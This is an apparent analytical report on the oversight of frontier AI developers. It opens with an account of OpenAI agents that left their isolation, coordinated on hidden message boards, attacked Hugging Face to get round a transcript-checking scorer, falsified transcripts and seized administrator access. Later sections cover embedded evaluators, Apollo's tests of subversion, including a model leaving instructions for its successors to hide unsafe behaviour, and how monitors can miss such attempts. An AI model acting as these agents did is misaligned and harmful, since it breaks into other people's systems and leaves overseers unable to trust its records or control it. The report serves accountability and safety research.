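OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Wijk and colleagues, 533 agents were active on the board once the attack was under way, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined it. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's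 research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark, but the investigation by Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for a general method of cheating. They had already worked out the answers that the scorer would accept, but they believed it would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained those answers. They attacked another company partly to get around this check, which OpenAI had never set up.

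At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained records that the agents had falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious experiments, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the scorer, not human readers. This is some comfort to OpenAI, but an investigator who relies on transcripts now has to consider whether the agents under investigation have altered them. The same doubt applies to the copy of the message board, which OpenAI made on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that held the board. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the copy, but could not rule it out.

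Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read, so the investigators assigned most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that its behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident they would have detected any. A model from another developer would have been less connected to the incident, but using one could have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records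 to a competitor.

The counts of agents and messages are the best supported of these findings, because the investigators could compare the board with the transcripts. Their explanation of why the agents acted as they did relies more on passages that GPT-5.6 Sol selected and summarised.

### What the investigators could not check

The investigation covered OpenAI's controls in much less detail than its agents. The investigators learned that the agents shared an internal store of software packages that was not designed to keep users' activity separate. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, as it does for tests of this kind. Those filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. Several OpenAI researchers said that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. But the investigation's terms excluded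 the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies.

The outside investigation also excluded everything after 13 July. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Platformer, agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July. The investigators did not examine this, or whether the agents had used the board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. OpenAI has acknowledged that the models also compromised credentials on four other platforms. OpenAI's own published report on the incident drew partly on the investigators' findings, but they did not see it beforehand and had no mandate to confirm it.

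In July, METR had listed the requirements for a full investigation of such an incident, and The Decoder summarised the list. The August investigation met only some of those requirements.

| METR's proposal | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only; OpenAI had deactivated the main model |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most of them missing a small part |
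| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months of work | Six days on the premises |

Without access to the main model or the training data, the investigators could describe the behaviour but could not determine how training had produced it. They also could not judge whether OpenAI's remedies would prevent it from happening again, which is probably what Hugging Face and other potential victims most want to know.

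OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private report, and removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues stated that, except where they noted it, no redaction was important to their conclusions. They also admitted that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders to investigate after a serious incident, and that this affected their decisions about drafting and redaction. The concern is reasonable as long as investigations are voluntary, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

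One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, blamed only OpenAI, for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. OpenAI does deserve some credit for supplying more data each time the investigators found a gap, but it also set the limits on where they could look for gaps.

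### A periodic assessment and an investigation after a failure

In both projects, agents overstepped their limits mainly to complete a hard task or to appear to have completed it. METR staff worked on both, so the findings are not independent, but the July evidence still adds support because it comes from a real event on a much larger scale.

The breach also seems to weaken METR's conclusion from the spring that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from a company that was actively investigating. In July, at least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI realised that its own models had carried out the attack. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so they were not a rogue deployment in METR's original sense, though Platformer cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that the takeover of the research cluster was a step towards one. The incident is a reason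 to ask how long a company might take to start investigating, but it doesn't refute METR's conclusion. Cotra herself called the attack a major warning shot in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

A periodic assessment can miss changes between rounds. METR's assessment window closed in mid-March, the unauthorised message boards were in use by May, and the next round was not due until late in the year. An investigation after a failure can provide detailed evidence about one event between rounds, but it can't show how common such events are. OpenAI's terms excluded whether the breach belonged to a broader pattern. A public incident also isn't good evidence that OpenAI manages risk worse than its competitors, since another company might have had a similar incident without detecting or disclosing it.

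Neither project examined how OpenAI's managers handled the warnings. An audit of risk management would need to establish who knew about the earlier message boards, who had the authority to stop the tests, and whether the company followed its own safety framework. Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who chairs the subcommittee that took up the incident, raised this issue in September. In a letter to OpenAI quoted in Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*, he accused the company of letting its agents continue for weeks after it learned of their behaviour, and complained that it had allowed its "partner auditors" to investigate only "limited information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also called the outside investigation incomplete and limited in scope.

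Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. Hawley said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). METR's president, Chris Painter, testified and urged companies and the government to publish more about models' capabilities, the effectiveness of safeguards and incidents of unwanted behaviour (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, seeking an order barring the company and its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. OpenAI says the case has no merit. If the case goes ahead, the court could require OpenAI to produce records that the outside investigators had no right to demand.

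## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked from records that OpenAI gave them afterward. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer with access to its systems and staff, can see some events as they happen. This direct observation is a fourth kind of evidence, alongside tests of models, reviews of developers' own evidence, and assessments of companies and incidents. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic expects evaluators to be able to watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about building and deploying it, and talk to employees, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

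Until recently, developers called in outside evaluators only shortly before a model's public launch, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. An evaluator who arrives that late may be unable to tell why a model passes a test. John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research, gives the example of a test of whether a model resists shutdown, which the developer may have trained the model to pass.

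Many researchers, including some at Apollo, also think that permanent outside observers could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They may be right, since OpenAI's models had been setting up unauthorised message boards for about two months beforehand. But an observer who noticed the boards could only have raised the alarm, and OpenAI would still have had to stop the tests.

Both companies' programmes go back to 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow the pace at which their models improve and promised embedded evaluators as a first step. Sam Altman then promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access" to internal systems.

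### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic announced the METR team's arrival on 15 October. The team's six members have company laptops and mostly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture.

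Architecture is the exception most likely to matter in a risk assessment. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs them. Binding agreements cover the team, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's material. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets but probably makes it harder for METR to compare what the team sees with what METR has learned elsewhere.

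METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. These terms are a clear improvement on those for METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, including one from the same month, because Anthropic had the right to block those reviews. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published. According to CNA, a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

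The value of these rights depends on what the redaction categories cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, privileged information and model architecture, which METR mostly cannot see anyway. If the list ends there, redactions should seldom remove the main evidence for a conclusion about risk. But Anthropic also considers information about its computing power and training commercially sensitive, and an assessment of the danger its next models may pose could depend heavily on both.

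Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to notice dangers before they reach the public. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal risk reviews, training records and incident reports, and to leave some of them unread.

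Krell is right that six people cannot read everything. They can still learn a good deal by tracing a few important claims to the underlying records, but they cannot vouch for the rest of the company. METR's team is also in a weaker position than a bank examiner because it is there at Anthropic's invitation.

### SecureBio, Accenture and the lower tiers

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the second tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. The third tier gives them similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

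SecureBio, which is in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights once the current review is finished. Until then, Anthropic can block publication, and the prospect of more access and wider rights gives SecureBio a reason to avoid displeasing the company in its review. Anthropic is also in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

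Anthropic's agreement with Accenture dates from 18 September, four weeks before the METR announcement. Under it, Faculty is to evaluate and red-team models and assess their alignment and safeguards. Anthropic said in its post that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, but in October it described all its partnerships except the one with METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

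Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, but they describe the purpose differently. Anthropic says the money will build capacity "in this area", meaning the evaluation of frontier AI. Accenture says in its press release that the investment is in "AI safety", which could cover much more than evaluators at Anthropic, and warns that statements of this kind are not promises. Spread evenly, $1 billion would be $200 million a year from each company, nearly three times the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August, so even a modest share of the money could noticeably enlarge the field.

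For now Anthropic pays Accenture directly. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic thinks that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) contrasts this view with the current contract. The companies were already doing business together. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that they were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. On the day of the evaluation agreement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on embedded evaluators. Accenture does not appear to meet one of the letter's minimum conditions, that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers.

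### Four assessments at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Whereas Anthropic had given one team broad access, OpenAI gave each organisation a separate question and the material it considered necessary to answer it. The material can include model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with staff, depending on the question. OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

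METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR can send inputs to checkpoints from the run, read records of what the model did in training and testing, and see what OpenAI's monitors recorded. It can then check whether misbehaviour it finds also appears in the monitoring data. METR sets its own priorities within the run, but OpenAI limited the work to this run, so finding no misaligned behaviour would be little evidence about other runs.

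METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, of how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in this monitoring in a pilot that ended in August. The terms of that pilot were much stricter. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not reveal on their own authority that it had done so.

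Transluce is to review the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the main training. Its findings should help readers judge other claims that rest on the same tests, though its main task is not to decide whether a model is safe.

Goodfire's researchers will use their company's software to find faults and check alignment during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. That seems fair, and the work may still make the models safer. But an outsider who helps correct a training run is poorly placed to judge the result independently.

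### Apollo's four claims

Apollo has the most clearly defined task. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and test four claims about subversion, which here means a model trying to get round the measures meant to keep it, or a later version of it, under human control. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions a case published by OpenAI in which GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

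The claims are:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

For the first claim, Apollo can check whether training ever rewarded a model for subversive behaviour. OpenAI will supply relevant code and data, along with reinforcement learning results that include the rewards and any available reasoning traces. Apollo can also query checkpoints from different stages of training, which may show when a behaviour appeared. A clear case of rewarded subversion would be strong evidence against the claim, while finding none would be weaker evidence for it, because Apollo sees only the material relevant to the agreed models and periods.

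The second and third claims are both that nobody has observed something, so they depend on the fourth. Suppose a model had attempted subversion three times and OpenAI's monitors had an even chance of catching each attempt. The monitors would miss all three one time in eight if the chances were independent, and more often if every attempt exploited the same blind spot. If Apollo found the fourth claim doubtful, a clean record from internal use would be much less reassuring.

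Apollo may find the fourth claim the hardest to establish. It can check whether monitors notice subversive reasoning that a model writes down, but, as METR objected to Anthropic's first sabotage report, a model might hide its intentions without writing out any reasoning about doing so. The third claim has one advantage over the second, because a model doing real work for OpenAI's staff has less reason to suspect a test than a model in one of Apollo's artificial scenarios.

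Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Each is to explain its methods and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may find this promise hard to enforce, because a record of how a training method went wrong could be both embarrassing and commercially valuable, and OpenAI would decide whether to treat it as intellectual property.

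### What employees can tell an evaluator

The agreement with Apollo applies the same principle to Apollo's reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

The rules on conversations are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest others. If someone outside this group approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it.

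Suppose an approved engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week. If the monitoring records showed the gap, Apollo could report it on that basis. If Apollo had no such records, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but it could not publish what the engineer said.

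The rule keeps rumours out of the reports, and an attestation is a formal statement that others can hold against the company if it turns out to be false. But the rule also means that an employee's concern may have to go through OpenAI before the public hears of it. If only a few people knew the fact, OpenAI could probably guess who had mentioned it.

Employees had recent reason to be cautious. OpenAI dismissed three people in early October 2026, and a spokesperson told CNBC that they had broken company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. OpenAI disputed this account and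 said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

Both accounts could be accurate. The employees may have broken the rules by sharing sensitive information with an evaluator, in which case the two sides disagree about whether the rules were reasonable and whether dismissal was proportionate. Their public statements cannot settle this. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who share Balesni's interpretation will probably be less candid with Apollo and METR.

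METR proposed its own terms for outside access on 14 October, about a week after the dismissals. Developers would allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish their assessments promptly, and disclose any redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would let employees raise concerns without first identifying themselves to management. Without prompt publication, a company could delay a critical report until after the model's release, even if it left the conclusions intact.

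Anthropic's announcement the next day met the third proposal fairly well, since it named the subjects that were off limits and gave METR the right to contest redactions. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo also meets much of it, because it lets Apollo describe the terms and limits of its work, a permission Apollo considers essential. The two companies differ much more on private interviews. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR, while OpenAI decides in advance who may talk to Apollo.

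### The promise of employee-level access

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the November agreements fall far short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed allowed to talk to employees. She said none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She thinks employees are important to evaluators because they point out what the evaluators have missed.

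The table compares the published terms, using the most detailed agreement at each company.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | METR assesses risks, incidents and practices | Apollo assesses four agreed claims, for specific models and periods |
| Staff access | Staff can talk to METR as to a colleague, apart from excluded subjects | OpenAI selects the staff; Apollo can suggest others |
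| Internal messages | METR's tools roughly match those of the risk teams, so probably some access | No access to Slack, according to Von Arx |
| Approval of publication | No veto over METR; redactions in narrow, fixed categories | Apollo draws its own conclusions; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence and has to attest to facts known only from staff |
| Payment | METR takes no payment; Anthropic pays Accenture | METR takes no payment; OpenAI generally offers evaluators money or free use of its models |
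| Dispute procedure | METR can publicly contest redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions and refused attestations limit its conclusions |

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time and help establish good practice. It said assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list and can use a process to obtain statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for assessing important safety claims.

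OpenAI is right that there is no standard, as Anthropic had also said in September. But that does not explain why OpenAI's terms are narrower than those its main competitor had announced a month earlier, or than what Altman himself had said. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, which he reads as a retreat from the stronger commitment. He still welcomes the work because OpenAI chose credible partners and is doing it voluntarily.

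Apollo's position also supports the critics. It holds that a truly independent assessment requires the same access an employee has, including all the data, logs and documents an evaluator would need if the developer were trying to hide something unfavourable. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. However, OpenAI's narrower approach will let readers check whether Apollo answered each of its four questions. A team with a broad remit could more easily leave out a subject without anyone noticing.

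### A first result from deep access

Neither embedded programme appears to have published findings by early December 2026. Apollo had not announced a start date, and even counted from the date of the agreement, four months would run to mid-March 2027. METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic is the best indication of what inside access can produce. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this project began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it.

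METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving from 12 August to 29 October, using data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the true figure as 1.3 to 3 times.

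The estimate was based partly on an index that Anthropic uses to combine benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published in the system card for its model Haiku 5.5, because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that three of these had finished training between July and October. An outsider could not have made this calculation without those models' scores.

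METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. In interviews, Anthropic's researchers said that they used the models mainly as assistants and that fully autonomous contributions were not yet driving progress. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because faster work by individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

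METR also listed reasons its main estimate might be wrong. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but was not confident, because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the project.

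According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's redactions covered the analysis of possible obstacles, so readers cannot check the part of the forecast METR was least sure about. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

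His argument is reasonable for technical methods, and no publication rule could remove the conflict entirely. It is less persuasive as a reason to let nobody outside METR see the evidence, because a second evaluator under the same confidentiality rules could check METR's reasoning without publishing anything. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. Readers could compare that analysis with METR's, but both would rely on the same private data.

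## Auditing against a general risk management framework

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI work on questions that each company agreed to. Companies also usually write the safety frameworks that outsiders check, and can rewrite them. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of substantial acceleration, but version 3.0 dropped the number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists this among several changes that made the company's commitments less specific. An auditor who used version 3.0 as the standard would have no grounds to object to the change.

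A general risk management framework contains requirements that the audited company did not write. If it requires developers to state how much risk they will accept, the auditor can report a developer's failure to do so. The auditor can also hold two developers to the same standard, which matters because several companies measure their risk against their competitors'. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival had already built an equally dangerous model without them, since Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. A developer could follow that clause and still exceed a fixed limit on risk.

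Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own criteria instead of only validating the ones a company has chosen. They also warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone tests one component properly and draws a conclusion about the whole company from that test.

### SaferAI's framework

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, SaferAI, 2025) adapts practices from aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries to AI. The framework's four parts are risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

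To identify risks, a developer starts with those that researchers have already described. It may leave one out only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and it must record why. Staff and outsiders then look for unlisted risks, a step Campos and colleagues call open-ended red teaming. They might discover that a model able to read very long documents can help with a biological weapon by using papers the user supplies, even if it learned little about the subject in training. Finally, the developer breaks each route to harm into steps whose likelihood someone can estimate. Nuclear engineers do this with event trees, which follow the consequences of a first failure, and fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its possible causes.

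The analysis begins with a risk tolerance, the level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires that a catastrophic aircraft failure happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance for AI as well. Until they do, each developer sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders can't easily tell what it is. The framework requires the developer to write its tolerance down, preferably as a probability and a severity. If severity is hard to quantify, the developer can describe a scenario, such as an attacker using a language model to damage critical infrastructure, and set a maximum yearly probability for it.

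Nobody can measure such a probability directly, so the developer needs two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, usually a model's score on a set of tasks. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for example how often attackers get past them. The developer sets paired thresholds, so that if the risk indicator reaches a certain level, the control indicator has to reach a corresponding one. In the paper's fictional example, if a model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the developer has to protect it at a specified security level. The aim is to keep the yearly chance of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1 per cent.

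Once a developer has set the risk tolerance and the capability threshold, the risk model determines the minimum standard for the safeguards. A developer that cannot meet that standard has to pause development. Experts have to judge how benchmark results relate to real damage. Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. Unlike most current benchmarks, one made of such tasks would have a meaning outside the laboratory.

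Under risk treatment, the developer implements safeguards and keeps checking them. Containment measures prevent the model from being stolen or escaping. Deployment measures, such as filters and checks on customers, limit what users can do with it. A sufficiently capable model also requires what the paper calls assurance processes, which are ways to show that a model able to cause serious harm will not do so. No process gave strong guarantees of this kind in early 2025, so the framework requires a credible plan to develop one. Developers also have to repeat their capability tests as they add computing power during training, and at fixed intervals afterwards, because better tools can make a finished model more capable. The tests are supposed to produce an upper bound on the model's ability, which is demanding because most evaluations can establish only a lower bound.

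Governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them. A named senior manager owns each risk. A chief risk officer advises and challenges these managers but owns no risks, because a person who has to meet a launch deadline is badly placed to challenge the launch. The board oversees the managers and the risk officer, and auditors test whether the arrangements work. Staff can report problems without fear of retaliation, and the company tells the public about its risks and how it manages them. The paper also recommends a risk register, which an auditor would probably ask for first. This continuously updated list gives each risk's owner, its level before and after safeguards, its indicators and the next actions.

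### NIST, ISO and the EU Code

The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. They correspond closely to SaferAI's governance, identification, analysis and treatment. An auditor could check whether a developer does work under each function and whether measurement results reach the people who manage the risk. But NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, so two developers could follow the framework equally well and accept very different levels of risk.

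ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the procedures an organisation uses to direct and correct its work on AI. An auditor checks whether the company has assigned responsibilities, follows its documented procedures and fixes failures. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, name BABL AI and Holistic AI as firms that audit against standards like this one, typically for companies that use AI models rather than build them. Passing such an audit would be only weak evidence of whether a particular model is dangerous.

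The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is the closest of the three to SaferAI's framework. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and signatories must give the European AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Code also requires signatories to document who is responsible for assessing how the company identifies, mitigates and monitors systemic risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. An auditor could check the board papers to see whether those results arrived before or after the company decided to release a model.

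### Compliance and adequacy

Homewood and colleagues discuss compliance reviews of a company's own safety framework, not adequacy reviews. But an auditor doing either kind of review against a general framework would also face the choices they describe.

To decide who should carry out the audit, the paper compares accounting, consulting, law, security and AI audit firms with evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. It rates the four largest accounting firms highly on everything except knowledge of AI, and evaluators highly on knowledge of AI but low on experience of compliance reviews. It therefore suggests that an accounting firm lead the audit, with specialist evaluators working under it.

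The reviewer can draw on four tiers of evidence. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describes how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence, such as approval emails, helps show that a procedure exists. To find out whether people follow it, the reviewer needs operational evidence, such as interviews with staff or a trace of one piece of work from start to finish. Technical evidence includes system logs, evaluation results and the reviewer's own tests. Each tier gives the reviewer more confidence but exposes more of the company's secrets. As an example of this risk, Homewood and colleagues cite an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later exploited it to reach the bank Capital One's data.

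The reviewer also has to decide how to rate what it finds. It can grade each commitment as the company wrote it, which takes little effort but leaves a lot to interpretation. Or someone can first translate the commitments into controls, which are specific measures that the reviewer can mark as present or absent. For example, if a company has promised to keep its safety case (the structured argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release, the controls might include two named people to monitor it and a review of the threats every quarter. The reviewer can also grade how mature each process is on a five-level scale, usually with the third level as the target. Controls are the easiest of these to verify, but a company could have every one of them in place and still have a safety case that is wrong.

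After the review, the company can publish nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report with planned corrections. It can also commit in advance to delay a release if the reviewer finds serious failures. Reviews can happen whenever the company likes, at fixed intervals, or in response to events such as a new model. Staff may behave unusually well when they know a review is coming. Homewood and colleagues point out that this could help if the review coincides with a release, when careful work matters most.

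They group these options into three packages and think leading companies could manage either of the first two in a first review. The "minimalist" package would be almost useless to outsiders. An accounting firm would read high-level documents, and the company would announce that a review had happened but would not have to change anything. The middle package, which adds an evaluation firm, staff interviews and a published overall result, is a more sensible minimum.

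Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy promised outside reviews about once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewers would not have judged whether the policy was good enough. Compliance with a general framework would not show that a policy is good enough either. A developer could meet SaferAI's requirement for a written risk tolerance with one that allows far too much risk, although it would have to justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries.

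### A worked audit of cyber risk

Suppose a developer claims that its new model's cyber risk is acceptable. Its written tolerance is a chance below 1 per cent a year that criminals will use the model to cause more than $500 million of damage. It also has a rule: if a model scores at least 60 per cent on a benchmark of hacking tasks, no more than 2 per cent of attempts to get past the safeguards may succeed. The new model scores 66 per cent, and 20 of 1,000 test attempts get through, so the developer has kept its rule. (All these figures are invented.)

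The developer's risk model assumes that 20 criminal groups will try to use the model each year. It puts the chance that a group gets past the safeguards at 2 per cent, the chance that the group then breaks into a suitable target at 10 per cent, and the chance that the damage exceeds $500 million at 20 per cent. The yearly risk is then:

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.20)²⁰ ≈ 0.8 per cent

This is within the tolerance. The auditor reruns the benchmark and gets the same score, and the safeguard test is also accurate. But the developer has confused the success rate per attempt with the success rate per group. Two per cent of attempts succeed, and a group that fails can try again. If its attempts are independent, a group that makes k attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98ᵏ.

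| Attempts per group | Chance that a group gets through | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 4% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 10% | 3.8% |
| 50 | 64% | 23% |

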